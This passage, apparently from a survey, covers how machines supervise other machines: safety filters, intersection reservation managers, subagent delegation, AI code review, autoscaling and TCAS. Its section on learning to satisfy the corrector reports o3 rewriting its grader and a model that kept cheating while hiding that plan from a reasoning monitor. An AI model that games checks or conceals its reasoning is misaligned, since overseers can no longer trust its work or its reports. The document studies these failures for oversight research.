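The decision module in the car example contains nothing about traffic, routes or how the main controller works. Even a much more capable main controller could not defeat it, because no controller can make the car accelerate faster than 3 m/s². *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The main controller can be as capable as its designers like, but it has authority over the machine only while the safety conditions hold. The backup can be far less capable because it only has to keep the machine safe, not finish the task.

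A safety filter works when the safety rule concerns quantities the filter can measure, physical limits restrict what the main controller can do in one cycle, and a safe response is available. As with a gate, the main controller must also be unable to bypass the filter, and a more capable controller would be more likely to find a way around it.

These conditions are much harder to meet when an action's danger depends on its meaning. A filter can check a car's stopping distance with simple arithmetic, but recognising a backdoor in a program may take as much skill as writing one.

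A supervisor's simplicity also matters to regulators, who have no accepted way of proving that a large neural network is safe. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* describes run time assurance as the most likely near-term route to certifying such controllers. ASTM, a standards body, has published a standard for its use in unmanned aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues caution that engineers still need some reason to trust the main controller, and that run time assurance should add to that confidence.

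### Wrong models and poor sensing

The safety proofs apply to a model of the machine, so they may not hold when the real machine behaves differently. If a wet road reduces the car's braking from 5 to 4 m/s², stopping from 20 m/s takes 50 m. If the backup takes over 43.2 m from the wall, the car hits the wall at about 7 m/s, even though the decision module followed its rule.

A smaller error of this kind occurred on the X-62A. Singletary and colleagues used a model that treated the aircraft as a point and ignored wind. In this model, keeping the commanded g-force between 0.2 and 4 g also kept the actual g-force within those limits. In flight, the actual g-force exceeded them by fractions of a g, because the aircraft took time to respond. This overshoot was harmless, but an equally small error could matter more close to the ground.

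Engineers can allow for such errors by computing every state the machine might reach instead of predicting a single path. Mehmood and colleagues did this for seven simulated robots in about two milliseconds per check. The range of possible positions widened with each step of the plan, so a longer plan needs more empty space around it.

Poor sensing can make a correct filter dangerous. A faulty navigation unit could make Auto GCAS roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so the system doesn't act when it detects a failure in equipment it depends on, which leaves the pilot without its protection. Ahead of tests planned for 2022, AFRL reported that the algorithms for a combined system to avoid both the ground and other aircraft were ready, but that the aircraft lacked a suitable data link for exchanging their positions.

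Systems built on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and many newer robots, may misperceive their surroundings. Zheng and colleagues propose that such models turn camera images into an explicit list of objects and relations, which a monitor can check against rules. But if the model leaves a pedestrian off the list, the monitor can apply its rules correctly and still let the car hit the pedestrian. Zheng and colleagues suggest passing on the uncertainty of each observation, so that the backup can take over when the evidence becomes too weak. Engineers would have to determine by testing how weak is too weak, which doesn't provide a formal guarantee.

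### Over-cautious intervention

Wider margins protect against errors but also make the filter intervene more often. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. Pilots can turn the system off, and one told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to do so.

The designers therefore measured when pilots would pull up. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. Based on the results, the designers chose a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment to recover. An intervention within that time counts as acceptable because an alert pilot would already have acted. Auto GCAS also stays inactive during landing and refuelling, when a sudden pull-up could itself cause an accident.

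### Tasks with no known safe fallback

A car can fall back on stopping, a drone on hovering, and an aircraft on circling at a safe height. Zheng and colleagues list only physical fallbacks like these for foundation-model systems, including emergency braking, restricted speed and aborting a landing. They require engineers to verify the safe controller over a defined range of conditions, and they acknowledge that many open-ended tasks are difficult even to specify. Without a clear description of what counts as safe, engineers can't compute a safe set or verify that a backup stays inside it.

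Part of the method also works for some digital tasks. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a company's system in which learned agents propose actions for tasks such as fluid simulations and satellite tracking. A rules engine checks each consequential action against hard limits, and the final decision rests on a validated physics calculation. This division depends on having a trusted calculation, which many tasks that people give to language models lack.

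Stopping isn't always safe for a software agent. An agent that halts halfway through moving a company's customer records may leave some customers in the old database, some in the new one and some in neither. Engineers can create a fallback by making the whole move a single transaction, which the database can undo if the agent stops early. This doesn't work for an email the agent has already sent.

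## Managers that grant permissions and assign tasks

A manager decides in advance what another system may do or what it should achieve, and leaves that system to work out how. For example, the route planner in Molina's self-driving car might revise its targets every few seconds, while the system below it has to correct the steering many times a second.

Engineers often stack several such levels, so that targets pass down and results pass up. In *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks*, Sifakis, Li and colleagues (2025) propose putting agents at every level of a telecommunications network, each pursuing its own goals as well as the network's. A manager can also control a system by granting it permissions. A gate usually approves or blocks one action at a time, but a manager's permission can cover a longer stretch of behaviour, such as a car's whole path across an intersection.

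### Reserving a path through an intersection

Dresner and Stone (2008), in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*, proposed replacing traffic lights with an intersection manager, a program that lets self-driving cars reserve a path in advance. Each car has its own driver agent, the program that drives it. A crossing works like this:

1. The driver agent sends a request with the car's expected arrival time and speed, its size, its acceleration and braking limits, and the direction it will take.
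2. The manager divides the intersection into a grid of tiles and simulates the car's path across them.
3. If the car would need a tile at a time when another car has reserved it, the manager refuses the request. Otherwise, it reserves the tiles and sends a confirmation that specifies the start time, the exit lane and how the car may accelerate.
4. The driver agent tries to arrive on schedule. If it can't, it cancels the reservation and makes a new request.

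The driver agent has much less freedom inside the intersection than on the way to it. The manager first simulates the car accelerating as hard as it can to its top speed, then simulates it holding a constant speed, and refuses the request if neither path is free. If driver agents could choose their own acceleration, the manager would have to reserve far more space for each car.

Suppose the paths of two cars share one tile. The eastbound car is 120 m from the tile and travelling at the speed limit of 15 m/s, so it would reach the tile in 8.0 seconds. The tile is 3 m long and the car is 4.5 m long, so the car would occupy the tile for (3 + 4.5) / 15 = 0.5 seconds, from 8.0 to 8.5. But a northbound car has already reserved the tile from 7.7 to 8.2 seconds. A safety margin of 0.2 seconds on either side closes the tile to other cars from 7.5 to 8.4 seconds, so the manager refuses the eastbound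 car's request.

The eastbound car then slows down and tries again. If it averages just under 14.3 m/s, it will reach the tile after 8.4 seconds and can have its reservation. The conflict delays it by about 0.4 seconds. In *Autonomous Intersection Management for Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, Au, Zhang and Stone describe a version in which the manager itself suggests a later slot.

A refused car must wait before its next request, for half a second or half the time until it expects to arrive, whichever is shorter. This stops cars from flooding the manager with requests and favours those closest to the intersection. If a car still has no reservation when it gets there, it must stop. A lost message can delay a car but can't cause a collision, because the car doesn't enter until it receives a confirmation.

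The 2020 survey *Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Intersection Management* lists three alternatives to tiles. The simplest allows only one car in the intersection at a time.

### Delays in simulation and mixed traffic

Dresner and Stone measured delay as the extra travel time an intersection causes. In their simulation of an intersection with three lanes in each direction, the average delay under the reservation system peaked at about 0.35 seconds. They report that reservations can cut delays by two orders of magnitude compared with traffic lights.

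A finer grid usually shortens delays. With two lanes in each direction, however, a grid of 3 × 3 tiles caused longer delays than one of 2 × 2, because cars travelling in opposite directions had to compete for the middle row.

These results assume that every car is autonomous. To include human drivers, Dresner and Stone kept the traffic lights and had the manager treat every path with a green light as occupied. Autonomous cars could still cross on red if they had a reservation. In *A Protocol for Mixed Autonomous and Human-Operated Vehicles at Intersections*, Sharon and Stone (2017) point out that this approach brings little or no improvement over ordinary traffic lights until about 90% of cars are autonomous.

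Sharon and Stone's own version adds sensors that count the cars approaching in each lane. If there are more cars than reservation requests, the manager assumes a human is driving one of them and keeps that lane's green paths clear. Otherwise, it can give those paths to other cars. In simulation, this reduced delays for autonomous cars even when they made up only 1% of traffic, but it didn't reduce congestion until they made up more than 10%.

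Au and colleagues studied cars that have cruise control and a radio link but still need a human to steer. The manager can't predict the exact path of such a car, so it reserves every tile the car might touch. When these cars replaced all the human-driven ones in a simulation, the average delay fell from 39.9 to 22.4 seconds. With fully autonomous cars, it fell almost to zero.

### Tests with real vehicles

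Real cars are harder to control than simulated ones. Quinlan, Au and colleagues (2010), in *Bringing Simulation to Life*, drove one real autonomous car through a real intersection among simulated traffic. To keep the car inside its reserved space, they had to increase the buffer around it from 0.25 m to 1 m, the time margin from zero to 2 seconds, and the gap between cars leaving the intersection from 0.5 to 4 seconds. In the example above, a 2-second time margin would delay the eastbound car by 2.2 seconds instead of 0.4.

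With these margins, a lower speed limit, and gentler acceleration, simulated traffic became congested above 200 vehicles per hour in each lane. Quinlan and colleagues then looked for ways to get cars across faster, such as keeping them from stopping before the intersection. They found that reservations could still outperform traffic lights and stop signs, but the advantage depends on how precisely the cars can drive.

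Farina, Todisco and colleagues (2026) note in *A Practical Implementation of Day-3 Cooperative Intersection with Automated Connected Mini-Cars* that advanced field trials typically involve only two or three vehicles and a single crossing. They ran four one-tenth-scale cars around a figure-of-eight track for over an hour without a collision. Each car proposed its own path and speed, and the controller replied with the times at which it could enter and leave each part of the intersection. The controller could only delay the times a car had proposed, so the negotiation was bound to end. *Miniature Testbed for Validating Multi-Agent Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a similar test in which a human drove one of five miniature cars. The system let that car cross, then resumed managing the other four.

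Some newer systems give the car less control. *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a roadside computer that takes over each car's speed and steering near the intersection and returns control afterwards. In trials on a Tokyo campus, it made decisions in about 42 milliseconds and kept a stopping distance of 8.5 m from pedestrians. This computer is closer to a remote driver than to a manager, since the car no longer decides how to cross.

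### Electronic institutions

An electronic institution is a set of rules for how software agents may interact, together with the programs that enforce those rules. In the standard design, each agent must communicate with the others through its own governor, a program that passes on only the messages the rules allow.

The rules rest on three main ideas, which an auction can illustrate:

- A role determines what an agent may do. A buyer may bid, for example, but only the auctioneer may close the sale.
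- A scene is one stage of the business with its own script. An agent might have to register in one scene before it can bid in the next and pay in a third.
- An obligation is something an agent must do because of an earlier action, such as paying for an item after winning it.

When an agent bids $50, its governor checks that the agent is registered as a buyer, that bidding is open and that $50 beats the current bid. If so, the bid goes through. The agent still decides whether to bid and how much.

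Obligations are harder to enforce because neither a governor nor a gate can force an agent to act, for example to pay or to issue a receipt. A governor can bar the agent from further auctions until it has paid. If the institution took a deposit at registration, the governor can also use it to pay the seller.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, treat electronic institutions as an early form of the layers that now govern AI agents. They also draw on an older distinction between regimentation and sanctioning. Regimentation blocks a violation before it happens, for example by refusing a bid made out of turn. Sanctioning punishes a violation afterwards, for example by keeping the deposit of a buyer who doesn't pay.

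The governor controls its agent more tightly than the intersection manager controls a car, because the agent's messages must pass through the governor if there is no other channel, while a car can physically enter an intersection without a reservation. Dresner and Stone guarantee safety only for cars that follow the protocol and don't seriously malfunction.

### Lead agents and subagents

A lead agent is a language-model agent that splits a task among other agents, called subagents. For each subagent, it writes a task description, chooses which tools the subagent can use and sets a budget, such as a maximum number of searches. When a subagent returns its work, the lead agent accepts it, sends it back or gives the task to another subagent.

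For example, a company may want to compare five software suppliers. The lead agent assigns one supplier to each of five subagents and gives each a web browser and a limit of 20 pages, but no email account. Each subagent decides which pages to read and reports the price with a link to the evidence. The lead agent can reject a report that has no link, or allow ten more pages if the price was hard to find. Because the lead agent can change the page limit, the limit is part of machine control, unlike a fixed limit on a payment card.

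Checking the reports matters because errors add up. If each subagent has a 95% chance of reporting correctly on its supplier, and their errors are independent, all five reports will be right only 77% of the time. If the lead agent catches 80% of the wrong reports and has them redone correctly, that figure rises to 95%. The gain will be smaller if the lead agent and its subagents run on the same model and tend to overlook the same mistakes. The lead agent may also split the task badly, for example by leaving out a sixth supplier, and checking the five reports won't reveal the gap.

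Limiting an agent's tools in advance doesn't prevent it from misusing the ones it has. Qin and colleagues studied a related problem with simulated agents that control robots. In their system, a separate layer decides which skills an agent may use in a given setting and monitors the agent as it uses them. The rules vary by setting because an action that is fine in simulation might need a person's approval in a room with people in it.

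Across 1,000 randomised trials, the layer blocked 96.2% of unauthorised actions, and other methods that checked actions only in advance did equally well. When conditions changed after an action had started, however, monitoring the action reduced the share of cases in which the agent carried on unsafely from 100% to 22.2%. A manager that grants permission for a long task therefore has good reason to combine it with a monitor, since the permission may stop being appropriate while the task is running.

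### Whether the subordinate can decline

One system manages another, rather than just coordinating with it, when the other cannot decline. A dispatch program manages a delivery robot if it can assign the robot a delivery regardless of the robot's own plans, or bar it from the road. If the program can only offer the delivery, and the robot can turn it down and carry on with its own plans, the two are coordinating.

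A subordinate may be able to decline some of its manager's decisions but not others. A driver agent can cancel its reservation, ask for another time or take a different road, but it can't ignore a refusal and cross the intersection anyway. A subagent may report that its task is impossible, but it can't give itself more tools or a larger budget.

Intersections can also work without a manager. *Replacing the Stop Sign*, by VanMiddlesworth, Dresner and Stone, proposes a system in which autonomous cars coordinate directly with one another. This system suits intersections with little traffic.

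### Badly set targets

Subordinates can follow a manager's instructions perfectly and still produce a bad result. In an early version of Dresner and Stone's simulation, cars had to keep a constant speed inside the intersection, so a car that had slowed down after a refusal crossed slowly and held its tiles for longer. This made the next car more likely to slow down too. In heavy traffic, an intersection made up of a single tile eventually locked up, even though every car had obeyed the rules. Letting cars accelerate as they crossed solved the problem.

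A manager whose only target is a low average delay can also meet that target while making some drivers wait longer. When only 5% of drivers were human, Dresner and Stone gave a green light to one lane at a time, which left more of the intersection free for autonomous cars. The average delay fell sharply, but in lighter traffic the human drivers waited even longer than they would have at ordinary traffic lights.

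### Information lost on the way up

The intersection manager receives only what the cars report, which doesn't include their order in the lane. In early simulations, cars further back sometimes reserved tiles that the car at the front needed, and then couldn't use them because the front car was in the way. The manager now estimates each car's distance by multiplying its expected arrival speed by the time until it arrives. A car due to arrive in 4 seconds at 15 m/s is about 60 m away, while a car waiting at the intersection is at zero. After refusing a car, the manager also refuses any car that seems to be further back in the same lane, until a nearer one gets a reservation.

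This estimate depends on cars reporting honestly. Dresner and Stone argue that cars have no reason to lie about their arrival time or speed, but an ordinary car could gain by claiming to be an ambulance. They suggest cryptographic keys to prevent this.

A lead agent loses information because its subagents condense what they read. A subagent might report a supplier's price of $40,000 but leave out that it requires a three-year contract. The lead agent may then choose the wrong supplier, even if it reasons correctly from the reports. It can open the sources itself, but if it does this for every report, delegating saves it little work.

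### Dependence on one manager

Cars under an intersection manager pass so close to one another that a planned near miss looks like an imminent collision. Driver agents therefore normally ignore the other cars that their sensors detect in the intersection and trust the manager instead. Dresner and Stone tested the danger of this by making one car stop dead in heavy simulated traffic, at an intersection with six lanes in each direction. They counted the cars that had crashed a minute later:

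| Manager's response | Average number of cars crashed |
|---|---|
| Carries on as normal | 90.9 |
| Stops granting reservations | 3.2 |
| Also warns the other cars, and all receive the warning | 1.8 |

The two lower figures assume that the manager learns of the crash immediately. For short delays, each second of delay did about as much harm as a fifth of the cars missing the warning. The manager can't simply cancel the reservations it has already granted, because it can't be sure the cars have received the cancellation.

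A manager that stops responding is less dangerous than one that keeps granting reservations after a crash. Cars without a reservation stay out of the intersection, so traffic stops but no more cars drive into danger. Farina and colleagues designed a backup mode for such failures, in which cars return to ordinary right-of-way rules. But in the version they tested, all the cars stopped instead if one triggered the backup mode, so a flat battery in one car could stop the other three.

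## Correctors that change the supervised system

A corrector responds to an error by changing something about the system that made it. Suppose a coding agent writes a function that crashes when a customer's name is missing. A corrector can change the agent's output by rewriting the function. It can also change the agent's settings so that the agent tests every function with missing names, or retrain the agent to make this mistake less often.

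These changes differ in how much of the system they affect. A wrong edit breaks one function, a wrong setting affects every task until someone resets it, and bad training may alter behaviour that nobody thought to check.

### AI review of AI-written code

AI systems now review much of the code that other AI systems write. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 changes that AI agents had proposed to projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. About 61% had no recorded review, and 59% of the rest were reviewed only by AI. Unreviewed changes seem to have become rarer since. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the unreviewed share of AI-written changes fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for human-written changes.

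*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes the reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its Codex models. It reviews every change proposed inside OpenAI, and by October 2025 it also handled more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company. Most earlier reviewers saw little more than the changed lines, but this one can search the whole codebase and run code, so it can check whether another program still depends on a function that the change deletes. GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when OpenAI gave it this access.

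The reviewer only writes comments, and the author of the code decides what to do about them, so the reviewer by itself is a monitor. It becomes part of a corrector when a coding agent receives the comments and edits the code without a person deciding each case.

Trębacz and colleagues want the reviewer to comment only when the expected benefit is positive:

P(correct) × *C*_saved − *C*_verification − P(incorrect) × *C*_false alarm

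Here *C*_saved is the loss that a correct comment prevents, *C*_verification is the effort of checking the comment, and *C*_false alarm is the damage a wrong one does. Suppose a bug would waste an hour later, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment with a 50% chance of being right is worth 30 − 10 − 10 = 10 minutes. With a 30% chance, it is worth 18 − 10 − 14 = −6 minutes, so the reviewer should leave it out. The reviewer should also leave out a comment about a typo that would save only two minutes, even if the comment is certain to be right.

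This approach misses some real bugs. Trębacz and colleagues accept those misses because developers tend to bypass a reviewer that raises too many false alarms, and then it catches no bugs at all.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes another way to reduce false alarms. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, then check the findings and rank them by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes and generally costs $15–25. Inside Anthropic, the share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The true error rate could be higher, since engineers may ignore a wrong comment without marking it. Only a person can approve a change.

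### How often comments lead to changes

Authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the OpenAI reviewer's comments. Studies of public projects give very different figures, partly because they count different things.

*Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang et al., 2025) studied an older generation of tools, many of which saw only the changed lines. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei et al., 2026) covered 278,790 review conversations up to November 2025. It counted a suggestion as adopted only if the final code was more similar to the suggestion than to the original code, so a different fix for the same bug didn't count. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari et al., 2026) counted the comments that someone had marked as resolved.

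| Source | What counts | AI reviewers | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Later edits address the comment | 0.9–19.2%, depending on the tool | 60% |
| Zhong and colleagues | The suggested code enters the project | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | The author changes the code | 52.7% | Not given |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Someone marks the comment as resolved | 54.8% (Codex) to 72.9% (Copilot) | Not given |

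Marking a comment as resolved is weak evidence of a repair. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that applying an edit, closing a discussion and establishing that the problem is gone are separate outcomes. Relying on the mark can also understate a reviewer's effect, because developers sometimes accept a comment but leave the discussion unresolved. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 unresolved discussions in which developers had replied. In 114, the developer had accepted the comment. In another 112, the developer explained that the code was intentional, and in 67 the comment was wrong.

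An accepted comment doesn't always improve the code either. Zhong and colleagues found that code grew more in size and complexity after developers adopted AI suggestions than after they adopted human ones. None of these rates measures how many bugs the reviewers missed.

### Changing the settings of a running system

In 2001 IBM warned that computer systems were becoming too complex for people to install, tune and repair. It proposed autonomic computing, in which systems manage themselves according to goals that people set. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) describes a manager program that watches and adjusts a managed element, such as a database or a server. According to *Methodological Considerations for Self-adaptive Systems* (2025), separating the manager from the managed element makes the design easier to reuse and its complexity easier to manage.

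The manager repeats a cycle called MAPE-K (monitor, analyse, plan, execute, knowledge). Suppose an online shop runs 50 copies of its checkout program, and checkout slows down during a sale. The owner wants responses in under two seconds and processors about 75% busy. *Towards Better Adaptive Systems by Combining MAPE, Control Theory, and Machine Learning* (2021) gives a response time under two seconds as a typical goal.

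1. **Monitor.** The manager collects readings and logs. Responses take three seconds, and the processors are 90% busy.
2. **Analyse.** It compares the readings with the goals and looks for a cause. If the database had failed, more copies of the checkout program wouldn't help, but the logs show only a rise in orders.
3. **Plan.** It works out how many copies would bring the load back to 75%. The answer is 50 × 90 / 75 = 60.
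4. **Execute.** It starts ten more copies, then goes back to monitoring to see whether they helped.

All four steps use shared knowledge. *Embedded System Evolution in IoT System Development Based on MAPE-K Loop Mechanism* (2022) lists a map of the system, past logs and policies as examples. If the logs show that ten extra copies didn't help yesterday, the manager can plan something else today.

The calculation in the third step comes from Kubernetes (2025), widely used software for running programs across many servers. Its autoscaler changes only the target number of copies of a program, and a separate controller starts or stops copies to match. One control loop adjusts the settings of another, as in Molina's example of the traffic lights. A manager that adjusts a plain server, which has no control loop of its own, is more like a thermostat switching a heater.

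IBM's design could have more levels. *The Autonomic Computing Architecture* (Telford, 2004) describes "orchestrating" managers, which turn business policy into goals for the managers below them. For example, a company might promise its best customers a response within half a second, and the lower managers would determine how to provide it.

Kephart and Chess warn that such systems reduce human error overall but greatly magnify the errors people make in setting goals. If the shop's owner types 7.5% instead of 75%, the same formula gives 600 copies. A cap on copies limits the damage, and Kephart and Chess also want managers to flag implausible goals.

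Some settings are easy to restore. In one of Kephart and Chess's examples, an accounting system installs five new modules, and tests find faulty results from three of them. The system immediately restores the old version, then looks for the faulty module, so the customer doesn't have to wait for the diagnosis.

### Delay and over-correction

A correction takes time to work, and a corrector that doesn't allow for this will overcorrect. The Kubernetes autoscaler checks the load every 15 seconds by default. Suppose each new copy of the checkout program takes a minute to start, so the 50 original copies are still 90% busy at the second check. A naive autoscaler would multiply the 60 copies it had already requested by 90/75 and request 72, then 87, then 105. Once all 105 were running, they would be only 43% busy.

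Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* explains how the software avoids this. Before adding more copies, it counts those that aren't ready yet as 0% busy. The average over 60 copies is then 50 × 90% / 60 = 75%, which is the target, so the autoscaler does nothing. It also ignores deviations of less than 10%. When the load falls, it uses the highest number of copies it has recommended in the past five minutes, which prevents it from removing copies it would soon have to start again.

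The general problem needs only a little algebra. Let *e*ₜ be the error at step *t*, and suppose the corrector removes a fraction *k* of the error it measures. With an up-to-date reading,

*e*ₜ₊₁ = *e*ₜ − *k* *e*ₜ = (1 − *k*) *e*ₜ

The error shrinks if 1 − *k* is between −1 and 1, that is, if *k* is between 0 and 2. When *k* is between 1 and 2, each correction overshoots, but the error still shrinks.

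If the reading is one step old, the corrector removes a fraction of the previous error instead:

*e*ₜ₊₁ = *e*ₜ − *k* *e*ₜ₋₁

Substituting *e*ₜ = *z*ᵗ gives *z*² − *z* + *k* = 0. The error shrinks only if both solutions for *z* have magnitude below 1. If *k* is zero or negative, one solution is at least 1. If *k* is positive and at most 1/4, both solutions are real numbers between 0 and 1. Above 1/4, they are complex numbers of magnitude √*k*. The error therefore shrinks only if *k* is between 0 and 1.

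The table starts with an error of 100. For the old readings, the error was also 100 one step earlier. Figures are rounded.

| Reading | *k* | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to date | 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 13 | 6 | 3 | Shrinks |
| Up to date | 1.5 | −50 | 25 | −13 | 6 | −3 | Overshoots but shrinks |
| Up to date | 2.5 | −150 | 225 | −338 | 506 | −759 | Grows |
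| One step old | 0.5 | 50 | 0 | −25 | −25 | −13 | Overshoots but shrinks |
| One step old | 1 | 0 | −100 | −100 | 0 | 100 | Repeats for ever |
| One step old | 1.5 | −50 | −200 | −125 | 175 | 363 | Grows |

With an up-to-date reading, *k* = 1 removes the whole error in one step. With a reading one step old, the same corrector never settles, and the error shrinks fastest in the long run when *k* is 1/4. A corrector with delayed readings must therefore make smaller corrections. It also needs some margin, because engineers rarely know exactly how strongly a change will act, and a second corrector acting at the same time may add to its effect.

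### Training on another model's judgements

Training can make a correction last, and one model can supply the judgements for training another. The best-known early example is Constitutional AI, which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022. They wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers, so they wrote a short list of principles, the "constitution", and had a model apply it in two stages.

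In the first stage, the model critiques and revises its own answers. Suppose a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model explains how. The model then receives one of the principles and an instruction to criticise its answer. It might write that the answer helps someone invade another person's privacy. It then rewrites the answer to fix the problem and can repeat the process with other principles. Anthropic trained the original model on the revised answers.

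In the second stage, the newly trained model writes two answers to each request, and a feedback model chooses the one that better fits a principle. A preference model is trained on many such choices to score answers, and reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to write answers that score higher. People still made the comparisons for helpfulness.

Developers now use AI judgements for more than harmlessness. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI relies on automated checks when it trains models to write code. These checks should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they raise more false alarms. The reviewer that developers use has the opposite priority, because its false alarms take up a person's time. The training checks can also use extra information about the task, while a reviewer of real code often has to guess what the author wanted. OpenAI trains its reviewer separately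 because a single system might do both jobs badly.

AI judgements contain errors, and some models make more than others. Cynthia and colleagues compared three models' labels for code review comments with labels that people had agreed on. On Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.74, GPT-4o 0.70 and the much smaller Qwen-3-8B 0.38. Two people labelling independently scored 0.86. These models are old and the labels weren't meant for training, but the same kind of mistake can enter training data.

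Random mistakes mostly slow training down, because they don't consistently reward any one behaviour. Consistent mistakes are worse. If a judge usually rates longer answers higher, the model it trains will learn to write longer answers, whether or not they are better.

These judgements, like a reward model's scores, count as control between running systems only if they keep changing a model after it is deployed.

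### Takeovers as training data

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that uses each takeover by the backup controller to retrain, during operation, the neural network that caused it. In the original Simplex design, the main controller learns nothing when the backup takes over.

While the backup is in control, the network keeps proposing commands, but the machine does not carry them out. A simulation computes what each command would have done. If a command would have triggered a takeover, the network receives a large penalty. Otherwise, its reward depends on how well the command serves the task. The network regains control once the machine is safely away from the limit.

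Phan and colleagues tested this on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. In 10,000 runs, the backup took over in 456, which led to about 71,000 training updates. They then tested the network by itself from 1,000 starting positions:

| | Before retraining | After 71,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that would have needed a takeover | 100 | 8 |
| Runs that reached the target | 865 | 970 |
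| Runs that ran out of time | 35 | 22 |

These 71,000 updates helped more than three million further samples of ordinary training, probably because the takeovers concentrated training on situations the network handled badly. But the obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the figures don't measure how well the rover would do somewhere new.

In another simulation, a network controlled an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes. Nothing can remove an excessive dose, so the backup's only safe action is to turn off the pump. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network. The backup took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600.

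The training signal can affect whether a corrected network keeps proposing unsafe commands. In a test with a simulated pendulum, Phan and colleagues replaced each unsafe command with a safe one and trained the network only on the replacements. It still proposed an unsafe command in all 1,000 test runs. When they instead penalised the network's original unsafe commands, it proposed none in 1,000 runs. The first network had never received a signal that its own choices were bad. A coding agent might have the same problem if another system repairs its work and only the repaired version enters its training data.

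### Learning to satisfy the corrector

Training against a corrector rewards whatever the corrector approves of, which may not be what its designers wanted. For the rover, the two are nearly the same. The backup takes over when the rover could no longer stop in time, so a network that avoids takeovers also avoids collisions, if the sensors and the simulation are accurate. A code reviewer has no such exact rule. A model can earn its approval by writing correct code or code whose faults the reviewer doesn't notice.

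This can happen without any intention to deceive. Suppose a model's code contains 50 ordinary bugs and 50 subtle ones, and the reviewer catches 90% of the ordinary bugs but only 20% of the subtle ones, flagging 55 altogether. If training then removes each kind of bug at the rate the reviewer catches it, the new code contains 5 ordinary bugs and 40 subtle ones, and the reviewer flags about 12. Flags have fallen by 77%, but bugs have fallen by only 55%. The reviewer's overall catch rate has also dropped from 55% to 28%, although the reviewer hasn't changed.

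Evidence of this problem comes from several kinds of training. Bai and colleagues found that too much training against the preference model made Constitutional AI assistants overly harsh or led them to add the same reassuring phrases to most answers. METR's transcripts show that OpenAI's o3 rewrote the function that graded its work. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a coding model when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. With enough of this training, the model continued to cheat but stopped writing about it.

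OpenAI watches for a similar effect in code review, where the same underlying model writes and reviews the code. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge they can't directly measure whether the model learns to get around its own checks. Instead, they compare how often the reviewer's comments lead to changes. The rate was 46% for code written entirely by Codex and 53% for human-written code, and they conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both. But this comparison covers only the problems the reviewer mentions, so a bug it has stopped noticing would not change either percentage.

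Another of their tests gives some reason for caution. As they gave the reviewer less computation, its ability to find known bugs fell faster on code written by the model than on code written by people. The test included only bugs that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, so it provides little evidence about bugs that both reviewers miss.

Outcomes that don't depend on the corrector's opinion are better evidence. OpenAI has seen fewer cases of code needing a bug fix after developers merged it. This suggests that the reviewer prevents real bugs, although better coding models could account for some of the improvement.

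## Equals that check one another

Machines can also limit one another as equals if they all follow the same procedure. Airliners use such a procedure to avoid collisions, and groups of computers use voting to overrule a faulty member.

### Two aircraft choose opposite directions

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on an airliner tells the pilots to climb or descend if a collision looks likely. About once a second, it contacts the transponders of nearby aircraft to find their distance and altitude. It divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time left before a possible collision.

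Suppose two airliners fly straight towards each other at 30,000 feet, with a closing speed of 900 knots. At that height, TCAS tells the pilots to manoeuvre about 35 seconds before they would meet, when they are 8.75 nautical miles apart. If each crew reacts within five seconds and then climbs or descends at 1,500 feet per minute, each aircraft changes altitude by about 700 feet in the time left. They therefore pass about 1,400 feet apart if one climbs and the other descends, but collide if both climb.

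The two units settle on opposite directions like this:

1. One unit, say on aircraft A, usually detects the threat slightly earlier. It predicts how much vertical separation a climb or a descent would give, and chooses to climb.
2. It sends aircraft B a message that rules out climbing, and repeats the message every second until the danger has passed.
3. B's unit checks for such a message before it chooses. It finds one, so it chooses to descend, and decides for itself how strongly.
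4. If both units detect the threat at the same moment, both may choose to climb. The unit whose transponder has the higher address number then reverses its choice.

The address breaks the tie because the two numbers always differ and both units apply the same rule. It is unrelated to which aircraft is better placed to descend. If the situation changes, the unit with the lower address can reverse both directions, but only once per encounter.

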